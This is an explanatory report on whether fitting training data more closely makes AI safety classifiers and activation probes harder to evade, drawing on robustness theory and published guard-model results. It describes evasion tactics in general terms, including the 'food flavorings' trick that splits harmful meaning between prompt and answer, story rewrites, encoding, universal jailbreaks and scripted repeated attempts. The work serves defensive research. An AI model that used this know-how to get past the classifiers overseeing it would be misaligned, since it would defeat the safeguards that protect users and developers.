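# Whether Fitting Training Data More Tightly Makes Safety Classifiers Harder to Evade

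## What a close fit and a hard-to-evade classifier mean

A safety classifier, also called a guard model or guardrail, is a model that labels a language model's inputs or outputs as harmful or harmless so that the surrounding system can block the harmful ones. AI companies add safety classifiers to their products because training a language model to refuse harmful requests does not work reliably. People keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get the model to answer anyway. Attackers also try to get past the classifier, which is called evasion. They usually do this by changing the form of a harmful request or answer while keeping its meaning.

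A safety classifier learns from labelled examples, and its developers can make it match those examples more or less closely. It is unclear whether a closer match makes the classifier harder to evade. A classifier that misclassifies some of its training examples has not fully learned the task, which suggests fitting it more closely. But a classifier that reproduces every label has also learned any mistakes and coincidences in the examples, and an attacker may be able to exploit them.

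### Where the classifier sits

An input classifier reads the user's prompt before the language model answers. An output classifier reads the answer, often while the model is still producing it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a system that uses one of each. The output classifier updates its harmfulness score after every token (a word or piece of a word), and the system cuts the answer off once the score passes a limit.

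The two classifiers read different text, and attackers have exploited this. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who got a model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that the answer looked innocent when read without the prompt. The paper's remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and answer together. Some publicly described classifiers can check text at several points in an exchange. *Shieldstral* (2026) presents a model that accepts a prompt, a response or both, and the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one version for complete texts and another that judges token by token.

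A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that takes as input the language model's activations rather than the text itself. Activations are the numbers the model computes internally while it processes a text. Since the model computes them anyway, a probe costs almost nothing to run. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their probes for Google's model cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as using a language model as the classifier.

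Deployed systems often chain these parts. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more compute and gives the final verdict. If an attacker gets past the probe, the exchange never reaches the second classifier, so developers of such chains set the first stage to flag generously.

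### Training, score and threshold

Safety classifiers are trained on labelled examples, 1.19 million for Qwen3Guard and about 1.23 million for the largest guard family in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026). People write some of the labels, but at this scale language models supply many of them. The Qwen Team had several models vote on each unlabelled example and checked the results against a small set of human labels, where they scored above 0.9 on F1 (a measure that combines misses and false alarms, with a maximum of 1). The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* says that some annotation noise remained, so a classifier that fitted the data exactly would have fitted the wrong labels too.

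For each example the classifier produces a score p between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the example is harmful. Training compares the score with the label y (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) by means of the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −[ y · ln p + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p) ]

If a harmful example gets a score of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. Training adjusts the classifier's weights step by step to lower the average loss over the examples.

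Error measures only whether a score falls on the wrong side of a threshold, while loss also depends on how close the score is to the correct label. With a threshold of 0.5, raising a harmful example's score from 0.6 to 0.99 cuts its loss from 0.51 to 0.01 but leaves the error unchanged. So a classifier can keep fitting its training data more closely long after it has stopped making mistakes on it.

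Developers vary this recipe. Sharma and colleagues apply the loss at every token of an answer and add a second term that rewards next-word prediction, to keep the model close to its original state. Cunningham and colleagues weight their probe's loss towards the tokens with the highest harm scores. Otherwise, the probe would be penalized for correctly scoring the harmless opening sentences of a harmful answer as harmless.

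A classifier also needs a threshold, the score at or above which the system blocks content. The threshold sets the operating point, which is the classifier's rate of false alarms together with its rate of missed harmful content. *Shieldstral* uses a threshold of 0.5. HaloGuard's developers set thresholds after training, using held-out examples.

### What counts as a closer fit

There are four common ways to get lower error or loss on a given set of training examples. One is to make more passes over the data. Kramár and colleagues ran 1,000 passes and saw at most mild overfitting, in which error on other examples rises while training error falls. Another is to start from a larger language model. A third is to train more weights on top of the same model, for instance by having a probe read every layer instead of one. Finally, developers can weaken regularisation, which covers techniques such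 as weight decay and dropout that stop a model from fitting its training data too closely. Weaker regularisation need not do harm. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) found that explicit regularisation can improve a network's performance on new data but is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance there.

These methods change more than how closely a classifier fits its training data. A larger language model has also learned more about languages, ciphers and chemistry in its earlier training, and it would have that knowledge even if its training error stayed the same. So when a larger classifier is harder to evade, its closer fit is only one possible explanation.

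Adding training data changes what the classifier has to fit, so it is a different intervention from fitting the existing data more tightly, though people often conflate the two. Adding ten thousand recorded jailbreaks to the training set may well raise training error, because there is more to get right, and still block a whole family of attacks. Adversarial training, which means training on attack examples that developers usually generate against the model itself, is partly a way of adding data. The mix of examples also matters. When the Qwen Team doubled the share of safe examples, the classifier labeled some borderline test cases differently.

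Lowering the threshold makes a classifier flag more prompts without changing the model's weights, so it is not a closer fit either. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) uses two thresholds for a single classifier of Bangla prompts, 0.43 for its experiments and 0.35 for uses where catching more harmful prompts matters. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) goes further and includes a "pessimistic" threshold equal to the lowest score of any known harmful example, so the classifier misses none of them. It then appears to fit the harmful examples perfectly, but it has learned nothing new and raises more false alarms.

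### Why comparisons need the same false-positive rate

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless content that a classifier blocks. A classifier that blocks everything is impossible to evade but useless. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) gives a toy example in which a classifier that answers "positive" to every input has the lowest possible error under attack but a large error on ordinary inputs. Real systems can also block too much. For example, the first prototype of Constitutional Classifiers refused about 44% of ordinary chat traffic.

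The Gemini probe results show that miss rates alone can be misleading. One probe missed only 0.8% of known jailbreaks in a test set, but it also flagged 44% of very long, harmless coding prompts. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 2.4% of the same jailbreaks but flagged only 1.2% of those harmless prompts.

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) shows why classifiers should be compared at the same false-alarm rate. Karne set each of seven classifiers to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. On 344 harmful requests that the protected language model answered in softened wording, the best single classifier let 153 through. The best pair, which blocked a request if either classifier flagged it, let through 108. But most of that gain came from blocking more, since the pair flagged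 1.8% of harmless prompts and the best single classifier let through only 116 when allowed to flag as many.

Long training tends to push scores towards 0 and 1, so a threshold of 0.5 can give one false-positive rate early in training and quite a different one later. A fair study of closer fits therefore resets the threshold for every version of the classifier to keep the false-positive rate the same.

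Anyone comparing classifiers at the same false-positive rate also has to name the harmless text used to measure it, because rates that match on one collection may differ on another. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a threshold set on one dataset does not carry over to another, and that its probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) make the more general point that a threshold chosen on validation data gives no finite-sample guarantee about false alarms in use.

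### Four errors and their sum

With the operating point fixed, the error that matters for evasion is the share of harmful examples the classifier lets through. This share depends heavily on where the examples come from. Training error covers the examples the classifier learned from, and error on new data covers fresh examples from the same source. Error under distribution shift covers data that differs from the training data, such as other languages, longer texts or another team's dataset. Error under adaptive attack covers examples that someone developed to evade this particular classifier, using its responses.

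The last error is a sum:

error under adaptive attack = training error + generalisation gap + shift gap + attack gap

Each gap is the difference between one error and the one before it. The figures below are invented, to show the arithmetic.

| Source of the harmful examples | Share missed (invented) | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | 0.1% | 0.1 points (training error) |
| New examples of the same kind | 1% | 0.9 points (generalisation gap) |
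| Data of a different kind | 12% | 11 points (shift gap) |
| Adaptive attack | 60% | 48 points (attack gap) |

A perfect fit directly removes only the first term, 0.1 of the 60 points. Any further effect would come from changes to the other three terms. If perfecting the fit also widened the shift gap by one point and changed nothing else, the classifier would be easier to evade. If it instead narrowed the attack gap by a quarter, that would remove 12 points, 120 times the direct gain.

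The sum is true by definition, so it holds for any numbers and doesn't explain them. Earlier research on image classifiers used similar sums. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) splits the drop in accuracy between an old and a new test set into three differences. Its "generalization gap" is narrower than the gap in the table, because it covers only random variation from sampling the new test set. The 2019 paper on robustness and accuracy likewise writes error under attack as ordinary error plus "boundary error".

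A shift gap can also be negative. The selected Gemini probe, trained only on short texts, missed 8.6% of short cyber-attack prompts and 3.0% of attacks within long prompts. A plain linear probe trained on short texts missed 13.7% of the short attacks and 99.1% of the long ones. Classifiers that perform similarly on familiar material can therefore have very different shift gaps.

The attack gap is hard to measure because it depends on how much effort the attacker puts in. Even an ingenious set of attacks, if fixed, measures error under shift, because nobody adapted those attacks to the classifier being tested. In the "adaptive red teaming" set for the Gemini probes, for example, a language model rewrote each harmful prompt once as a story, with no feedback from the probe. Kramár and colleagues had first tried a version with repeated feedback, but dropped it because it did not do significantly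 better.

### Why average error misleads about attackers

Suppose a classifier lets through 0.1% of harmful attempts. As an average that sounds excellent. But an attacker can try again, and needs only one success. If every try passes independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of getting past the classifier, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The chance reaches 50% after 693 attempts. Cutting the pass rate tenfold, to 0.01%, raises that number to about 6,900, which would be a real obstacle for someone typing each attempt by hand but only a minor one for an attacker using a script.

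Real attempts are not independent, however, and this can help or hurt the attacker. A classifier normally gives the same text the same verdict every time, so repeating a blocked prompt gains nothing, and near-copies of it will tend to fail too. But an attacker who notices which word triggered the block can improve the next attempt. A successful attempt may also be reusable. A universal jailbreak is a single prompting strategy that gets past the safeguards on most harmful queries in a domain, so an attacker who finds one does not have to start again for the next question.

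Harmful requests also differ in how easily they pass. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) studied repeated jailbreak attempts on language models with no separate classifier and found that the formula above described each prompt well. The average over prompts behaved differently, because for some models a small share of prompts had extremely low success rates and kept failing for thousands of tries. For example, suppose one request in a hundred passes 10% of the time and the other ninety-nine never pass. The average pass rate is 0.1%, but a thousand tries on each would get only 1% of the requests through, compared with 63% if every request had a 0.1% pass rate.

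The number of remaining errors matters less to an attacker than whether they are easy to find and useful. A closer fit could cut the average error tenfold and still help the attacker if the remaining errors clustered somewhere easy to guess.

### Two expectations

One might expect a closer fit to draw a more accurate boundary between harmful and harmless content, leaving less room to disguise harmful content. Qwen3Guard's training data deliberately includes pairs such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the classifier does not treat the word "make" as a sign of danger. A loosely fitted classifier can get many such pairs wrong. To fit them closely, it has to use some feature that separates them, and the most widely available one is what the person wants to make.

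Results on images give this view some support. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two well-known image collections and found that classifiers with higher accuracy on the old tests also did better on the new ones. On one of the collections, each extra percentage point of accuracy on the old test went with about 1.7 points on the new one. Fitting the training data perfectly need not hurt accuracy on new images. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes experiments in which error on test images kept falling as networks grew past the size they needed for zero training error. Nobody in these studies was trying to fool the classifier, so the results are evidence about the generalisation and shift gaps but don't show what happens to the attack gap.

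The other expectation is that a more closely fitted classifier will memorise accidents of the data. Neural networks can do this. In the 2016 paper on rethinking generalisation, networks trained on images with completely random labels reached zero training error but did no better than chance on new images.

A network that memorises labelling mistakes can also repeat them on new cases. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) relabelled 30% of the dogs in a training set as cats and trained a network until it fitted every label. The network then labelled roughly 30% of the dogs in the test set as cats, but did not mislabel other classes this way. If safety classifiers behave similarly, and labellers often marked one kind of harmful request as safe, the classifier would do the same in deployment at about the same rate. An attacker would only have to discover which kind of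 request it was.

The two expectations conflict less than they seem to, because they assume different things about the data. The first assumes clean labels, while the second assumes wrong labels or quirks such as dataset shortcuts, which are features that predict the label only because they reveal which dataset an example came from. Attack examples are a further case, since fitting them closely might teach the classifier the general idea of an attack or only the wording of the attacks in the training data.

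The accurate-boundary view and the memorisation view predict different results when the data is held fixed and the classifier is trained for longer or with more trainable weights. If the accurate-boundary view is right, misses on held-out attacks should fall along with training error, at an equal false-positive rate. If the memorisation view is right, those misses should level off or rise while training error keeps falling. Supporting the accurate-boundary view in theory requires finding conditions under which fitting every example also shrinks the region where an attacker can succeed, while supporting the memorisation view requires a proof that errors remain near the memorised points.

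If the boundary is improving, small edits to familiar inputs should change the classifier's verdicts less as the fit tightens. If the classifier has memorised surface details, a changed spelling or a paraphrase should flip its verdicts on the examples it fits best. Tests on unseen datasets can show whether an advantage on familiar data carries over, as it did for images, or disappears.

Red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, comes closest to measuring the error that developers care about. Red-teamers should need more hours per successful attack if the classifier has a better boundary, and should find weaknesses early if it has memorised accidents in the training data. But they usually face whole systems that differ in data, size, threshold and architecture, so their results can show that one system is harder to evade than another, but not that a closer fit is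 the reason.

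## Theory: how memorising wrong labels and weak cues leaves errors to find

According to the memorisation view, a classifier that reproduces every training label makes errors on inputs near the examples it memorised. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) proved a version of this for wrong labels. Other researchers had found that a large network can fit every training example exactly (interpolate), wrong labels included, and still do well on new data, which they called benign overfitting. Sanyal and colleagues showed that such a network can still make many errors when someone chooses the inputs to cause them.

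### One wrong label, many exposed inputs

Suppose a labeller marked a harmful request as harmless. A classifier that interpolates, meaning it fits every training label, gives that text a low harm score. If it judges every other text correctly, its error on new data is close to zero, because new requests almost never match the mislabelled one. But an attacker chooses what to send, and can get past the classifier if they can turn their own harmful request into the mislabelled text. An attacker can therefore have many starting points from which to reach even a tiny region of error.

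An invented example shows how quickly this adds up. A training set of 50,000 examples with 1% wrong labels contains 500 errors. Assume that all 500 are harmful texts labelled harmless, and that each lies within reach of 0.5% of harmful inputs, independently of the others. A given harmful input is out of reach of one error with probability 0.995, and out of reach of all 500 with probability

0.995^500 ≈ 0.08

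So about 92% of harmful inputs have an error within reach. Correcting nine-tenths of the wrong labels would still leave about 22% with an error within reach. These figures depend heavily on the independence assumption. If the 500 errors fell into 20 tight clusters, and any input that could reach one error in a cluster could reach them all, only about 10% of harmful inputs would have an error within reach.

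The theorem of Sanyal and colleagues replaces independent reach with conditions on the data. Treat each input as a list of numbers, such as pixel values, and call the set of inputs within distance ρ of some centre a ball. The theorem assumes that K balls together hold a share c₁ of the data, that each holds at least c₂/K of it, and that all inputs in a ball truly belong to one class. Random mistakes then flip each training label independently with probability η. If the number of training examples m satisfies

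m ≥ (K / (η·c₂)) · ln(K / δ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, an attacker who can change inputs by up to 2ρ can fool any classifier that fits the training set exactly, on at least a share c₁ of inputs.

The proof is mostly a counting argument. With that many examples, every ball very probably contains one with a flipped label, and that example is at most 2ρ from any other point in the ball. For 1,000 balls that split 90% of the data equally, 1% wrong labels and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 1.1 million examples, roughly the size of Qwen3Guard's training set. But harmful prompts may not cluster nearly that tightly, and more balls would require more examples.

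Sanyal and colleagues also tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. As they randomised more of the training labels, error under attack rose sharply, much faster than ordinary test error. In a simplified version of the task, most successful attacks landed close to mislabelled training images of the opposite class. The network learned the correct labels first. After 20 iterations it separated the clean examples well and was much harder to fool than after 160, when it had also fitted the wrong labels. Stopping training early can therefore help, at least when the labels contain random mistakes.

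Adversarial training had a similar effect. With random labels on 15% of the digits, an ordinary network reached 100% training accuracy, whereas an adversarially trained one got 997 training examples wrong, 994 of them from the randomised group. But adversarial training also fails to fit rare examples with correct labels. In one series of networks, accuracy on ordinary test images fell from 95% to 82% at the strongest setting. A safety classifier that failed to fit its rare examples might miss an obscure poison or an uncommon dialect, so a looser fit has drawbacks too.

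### How much depends on the kind of mistake

*A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) removed the assumptions about balls. It proved that for any data in a bounded region, with randomly flipped labels and enough examples, every interpolating classifier is vulnerable on at least a quarter of inputs. For the handwritten digits, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that "enough" means about 10^784 examples, although the effect had already appeared with 50,000.

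A much stronger theorem would need further assumptions. Paleka and Sanyal placed examples so far apart on a high-dimensional sphere that a classifier can memorise a huge number of wrong labels and remain robust, because hardly any other input comes near them. At realistic sizes, fitting wrong labels exactly therefore doesn't by itself make a classifier vulnerable. Paleka and Sanyal suspect that real networks are less robust because of the boundaries they tend to draw. The region of error around a wrong label can spread in directions where no data corrects it.

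They also compared random mistakes with human ones, using a collection of small photographs on which about 9% of the human labels were wrong. A network that fit the human labels exactly was almost as robust as one trained on clean labels, while the same rate of random mistakes reduced robustness more. People tend to mislabel odd images, which have few neighbours. The invented example treats mistakes as if they were scattered at random, so its figure of 92% is probably too high.

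Safety classifiers may not benefit fully from this. The language models that label much of their training data will probably mislabel the same kind of request every time. If the classifier repeats such a mistake on new requests, as happened in Nakkiran and Bansal's experiment, an attacker doesn't need to get close to a particular training example. The photograph experiment also measured vulnerability on typical test images, whereas an attacker can start from an unusual request.

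### Exact fitting when every label is right

Fitting training data exactly can leave errors for an attacker to find even when every label is correct. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) studies this in linear models. The inputs are random vectors with a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, the correct output depends on one direction in the input space, and there are more input dimensions than training examples. Many models then fit the data exactly, and ordinary training finds the one with the smallest weights. Since the examples don't cover every direction, this model recovers only part of the correct direction and also gives some weight to irrelevant ones. An attacker can push the input along the irrelevant directions, which changes the model's output but not the correct answer.

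Ridge regularisation adds a penalty λ times the squared size of the weights, so the model no longer fits the data exactly. The model recovers even less of the correct direction but also gives less weight to the irrelevant ones. This slightly increases error on ordinary inputs but can reduce it under attack. The figures below come from evaluating the formula of Donhauser and colleagues with twice as many dimensions as examples and an attacker who can change inputs by up to 0.4.

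| Fit to clean data | Squared error on ordinary inputs | Squared error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Exact (λ = 0) | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Looser (λ = 0.2) | 0.52 | 0.75 |

The gain is small, but it is in the direction the memorisation view predicts, and it occurs with clean labels. Donhauser and colleagues found a clearer effect in linear classifiers with adversarial training. When they kept weakening the penalty long after the classifier got every attacked training example right, error on new inputs rose, both with and without an attack. This is robust overfitting, in which error on training attacks falls while error on new attacks rises. A moderate number of wrong labels reduced error under attack because it made an exact fit impossible, but a well-chosen penalty worked better.

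Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, found a much more severe effect, but it depends on noise in the labels. In their linear model, error on ordinary inputs shrinks to zero as examples accumulate while error under attack grows without limit. The inputs have many directions in which they barely vary. To match the random part of the labels, the model puts large weights on those directions. Ordinary inputs hardly move along them, so the weights do little harm until an attacker moves an input that way. If α is the largest change the attacker can make and ‖w‖ is the size of the model's weights, then

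error under attack ≥ ordinary error + α²·‖w‖²

where both errors, and ‖w‖², are averages. Without noise, the exact-fit weights are never larger than the true ones, and Hao and Zhang conclude that the model is then robust. This doesn't contradict Donhauser and colleagues, who showed only that a looser fit would have been somewhat better. In these linear models, exact fitting costs a little when the labels are clean and potentially a lot when they are noisy.

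Loosening the fit does not always solve the problem, either. Hao and Zhang proved that under some further conditions no ridge penalty gives both a near-optimal ordinary error and a low error under attack. By contrast, Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, proved that an adversarially trained linear classifier can fit wrong labels and still come close to the lowest possible error under moderate attacks. Hao and Zhang attribute the difference to a low noise level. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) also discusses whether any method can fit its data exactly and be provably robust, and notes that results about particular interpolating methods do not rule out more robust ones.

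### Accurate cues that an attacker can flip

A classifier can also be easy to fool without having memorised anything. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task with two classes, +1 and −1. One reliable feature matches the class 95% of the time. Another d features are weak. Each is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of η times the class, where η is small.

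With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless. But their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it is centred three standard deviations on the correct side of zero and gives the right class 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will rely on it. An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong class, a barely noticeable change, moves the centre to three standard deviations on the wrong side. The accuracy of a classifier that uses only the weak features then drops to about 0.1%. The same shift cannot flip the reliable feature, which is either +1 or −1.

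No cleverer classifier escapes the problem. In 5% of ordinary cases the reliable feature is wrong and contradicts the weak ones. A classifier with 99% accuracy can afford to follow the reliable feature in at most a fifth of these cases, since it may make mistakes on only 1% of all inputs. After the attack, the reliable feature is right in 95% of cases and the weak ones contradict it, and to the classifier these inputs look exactly like the earlier conflicts. It therefore follows the reliable feature at most a fifth of the time, which gives at most 19% accuracy. In general, if the reliable feature is right with probability p and the classifier's ordinary error is e, then

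accuracy under attack ≤ e · p / (1 − p)

At 96% ordinary accuracy, the limit under attack is 76%, while at 95% a classifier can use the reliable feature alone and keep its 95% under attack. The last few points of ordinary accuracy therefore sharply lower the limit. This holds even with clean labels and unlimited data, so more examples of the same kind would not help. Changing the training objective does help. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a standard linear classifier trained on ordinary inputs falls below 1% accuracy under attack, while one trained against the attack matches the accuracy of the reliable feature.

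Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for such cues in real images. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does so after the worst change an attacker is allowed to make. A useful feature that loses this correlation under attack is non-robust. To test whether non-robust features carry real information, they altered each training photograph imperceptibly so that an existing network mistook it for another class, then labelled it as that class. Every label in the new training set therefore looked wrong to a person.

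A new network trained on these photographs still classified 63% of ordinary test photographs correctly when the wrong classes were random, compared with 95% after normal training and 10% by guessing. Accuracy was 44% when the wrong classes followed a fixed rule, which made everything a person could see in the photographs point to the wrong answer. The imperceptible patterns must therefore be cues that hold on new data. Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust classifier, so a close fit was not a problem once the fragile cues were removed.

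This explanation doesn't cover every attack. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed attacks that use no such features, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots in one set of weights. Different networks trained on similar data tend to pick up the same fragile cues, so an attacker can develop an attack on their own model and then use it on the real target. This doesn't work for adversarial bugs, because they are specific to one model's weights.

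### What carries over to text

These theorems mostly concern attackers who make small numerical changes. Words can't be changed by a numerical amount such as 0.06, and someone who wants to get past a safety classifier has no reason to keep the changes small. They can translate a request, encode it or turn it into a story, as long as it keeps its meaning.

The counting argument about wrong labels needs only groups of inputs that an attacker can turn into one another, such as all the wordings of one harmful request, rather than distances between inputs. If the training set labels one wording as harmless and the classifier reproduces that label, anyone making the same request can use that wording to evade the classifier. It doesn't help with other requests, so the invented reach of 0.5% looks high for text. The theorems prove only that an error exists, not how hard it is to find. On images an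 attacker can often follow the classifier's gradient to the error, but an attacker who sees only whether a text was blocked may need a very large number of attempts to find one memorised wording.

The linear results seem most relevant to probes, which take numbers as input, namely a language model's activations. But an attacker can change those activations only by changing the text, so they cannot push them in any direction. The results on exact fitting also assume more dimensions than examples. A linear probe usually has thousands of weights, so it generally cannot memorise a million training examples. A classifier built from a whole language model can memorise that many, but it isn't linear.

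The argument about weak cues carries over best. It requires only that some cues predict the label and that an attacker can change them without changing the meaning. Text has many possible cues of this kind, such as blunt phrasing, typical vocabulary, length and language. Tsipras and colleagues note that the right set of allowed changes depends on the field. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) makes the same argument without limiting the size of the change, saying that accuracy on fixed data often relies on shortcut correlations that break when conditions change. How strong these shortcuts are in real safety datasets has to be measured.

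Sanyal and colleagues object that no classifier can be both accurate and robust on the task of Tsipras and colleagues, whereas people manage to be both. The objection also applies to text, because a person can usually recognise a request for a bomb recipe however polite its wording. But Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar task in which a perfect classifier exists and ordinary training still finds a fragile one.

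Much depends on how accurate the classifier's most reliable cue is. If a classifier can recognise the meaning of a request well enough to be right 99% of the time, it can reach 99% accuracy without relying on anything an attacker can flip. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, training it beyond 99% makes it vulnerable. At 99.9% ordinary accuracy, its accuracy under attack would be at most 9.9%.

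## Theory: why a robust fit needs more data and larger models

The results on wrong labels and weak cues do not rule out a classifier that fits its training data and is still hard to fool. Other theorems estimate how many training examples or adjustable weights such a classifier needs.

### Why robustness takes more examples

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies a task with two classes, +1 and −1, and no labelling mistakes. Each class has a centre in d dimensions, and the two centres are mirror images of each other. An input is its class's centre plus Gaussian noise in every coordinate. An attacker may change each coordinate by up to ε.

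Suppose d is 10,000, each coordinate of a centre is either +1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. A single coordinate is almost useless for classification, but the noise largely cancels across all 10,000. A simple classifier can store one example of class +1, multiply each of its coordinates by the matching coordinate of a new input, and add the products. For a new input of class +1, the total averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600. It has the right sign more than 99.9% of the time, so one example is enough for ordinary accuracy.

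The same classifier fails under attack. Its stored example is mostly noise, with coordinates of average size 4 instead of 1, and the attacker can use all of them. Changing each coordinate of an input by 0.5 in the worst direction lowers the total by about 20,000, so the classifier misclassifies nearly every input. Storing the average of ten labelled examples instead (with the signs of the −1 examples reversed) removes much of the noise. The attack then lowers the total by only about 7,500, and the classifier misclassifies fewer than 1% of inputs.

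The whole improvement comes from the nine extra examples. A closer fit could not have produced it, because the one-example classifier already fits its training set perfectly. It classifies its training example correctly even under attack, since that example's dot product with itself is about 260,000.

Schmidt and colleagues let the noise grow with the dimension, in proportion to d^(1/4), which is about as much as a one-example classifier can tolerate. Averaging n examples divides the noise by √n, so the number of examples needed to offset it grows with the square of the noise, which is √d. Their result is

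examples needed for robustness ≈ ε²·√d

up to a constant and a factor of log d. For d = 10,000, √d is 100. Ignoring constants, logarithms and the size of the attack, a robust classifier therefore needs about 100 examples where an ordinary one needs 1. The formula is more useful for its growth rate than for exact counts: a hundred times as many dimensions require ten times as many examples.

No training method avoids the need for more data. With too few examples, the best estimate of the centre is so close to zero in every coordinate that an attacker can subtract it from the input. The two classes then look the same to anyone who has only the training data, so any classifier trained on that data is wrong about half the time. The attacker can compute this estimate from the training data without access to the classifier.

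However, the amount of data a robust fit needs depends on the kind of input. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose coordinates are all exactly +1 or −1. Rounding each coordinate back to the nearer of the two undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is again enough. A rough equivalent for text would be to convert lookalike characters back to ordinary letters before classifying a prompt. That would block one kind of attack without any new training data, but no such simple step undoes a paraphrase.

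Real images showed a similar gap. Schmidt and colleagues trained a network on attacked versions of small photographs until it classified nearly all of them correctly. It then classified 87% of new, unaltered photographs correctly, but only 47% of new photographs altered by the same attack.

### When robustness costs no extra data

Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. This is compatible with the result of Schmidt and colleagues. Hanneke and Shaeiri count the examples needed for the hardest possible data, and that number is large even without an attacker. For linear classifiers in 10,000 dimensions and an error of 1%, it is on the order of a million. The task Schmidt and colleagues studied is so much easier that the number of examples it needs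 can rise from 1 to 100 and still be far below a million.

The guarantee also requires a particular training method. Idealised adversarial training, which chooses the classifier with the fewest errors on attacked training examples, can fail even when a perfectly robust classifier exists. Hanneke and Shaeiri train many classifiers this way, each on a random subset of about half the examples, and take a majority vote. When a perfectly robust classifier exists, each one correctly classifies every permitted variant of the examples it was trained on, so it can make mistakes only on the examples left out. A sufficiently simple family of classifiers cannot produce enough different patterns of mistakes for the vote to fail on many examples.

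The method requires researchers to specify every change an attacker could make. For images, they can set a limit on how much each pixel changes, but nobody can list all the ways to reword a harmful request, so the guarantee doesn't cover paraphrases.

Settling for less than full robustness can also reduce the amount of data needed. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes cases where resisting all but a small share of the possible changes takes no more data than ordinary learning. This partial robustness could stop someone who rewords a request at random a few times, but it is much less useful against a persistent attacker.

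### Why a smooth fit takes more weights

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, studied how large a model must be to fit its training data robustly. They measured robustness by the Lipschitz constant L, which is the most a model's output can change per unit change of its input. If L is 1, an attacker must change the input by at least 0.8 to lower a harm score from 0.9 to 0.1. If L is 10, a change of 0.08 may be enough.

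Their theorem concerns noisy labels. When labels are partly random, even the best possible predictor has some error on them, called the noise level. A model can get below the noise level on its training set only by matching some of the randomness. Bubeck and Sellke proved that if a model with p adjustable weights gets clearly below it on n examples in d dimensions, then, ignoring constants and logarithms,

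L ≥ √(nd / p)

With a million examples in 1,000 dimensions, nd is 1 billion. A model with 10 million weights then has a Lipschitz constant of at least about 10, and the minimum falls to about 1 for a model with 1 billion weights. Fitting n examples at all takes roughly n weights, and fitting them smoothly takes about nd, which is d times as many.

The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of high-dimensional data that means a smooth function has nearly the same value on almost all inputs. The probability that such a function matches n random labels is therefore very small, at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p weights can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions. For one of them to match the labels, p has to be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the bound.

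Under the bound, a smooth fit requires a large model, but size alone doesn't guarantee one. A model with a billion weights can still have a Lipschitz constant of 1,000, because training isn't guaranteed to find a smooth solution. Even a smooth solution may be useless on new inputs. Bubeck and Sellke show that their bound is nearly the best possible by constructing a function with a small bump at each training example and the value zero everywhere else. This function uses about nd weights, fits every label and is smooth, but it outputs zero for practically every new input. They call the relation between smoothness, training error and error under attack on new data "a fantastic open problem".

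The bound also depends heavily on label noise. With clean labels, a small model might fit all the data smoothly, and the theorem does not apply. The bound therefore gives the model size needed to fit noise smoothly. Developers could avoid that requirement by not fitting the noise, and Bubeck and Sellke suggest stopping training once the error falls to the noise level. They also speculate that difficult examples might play the same role as noisy ones. If so, a robust classifier of handwritten digits would need an estimated 1 to 10 million weights under their bound. Actual robust networks used between 0.2 and 3 million.

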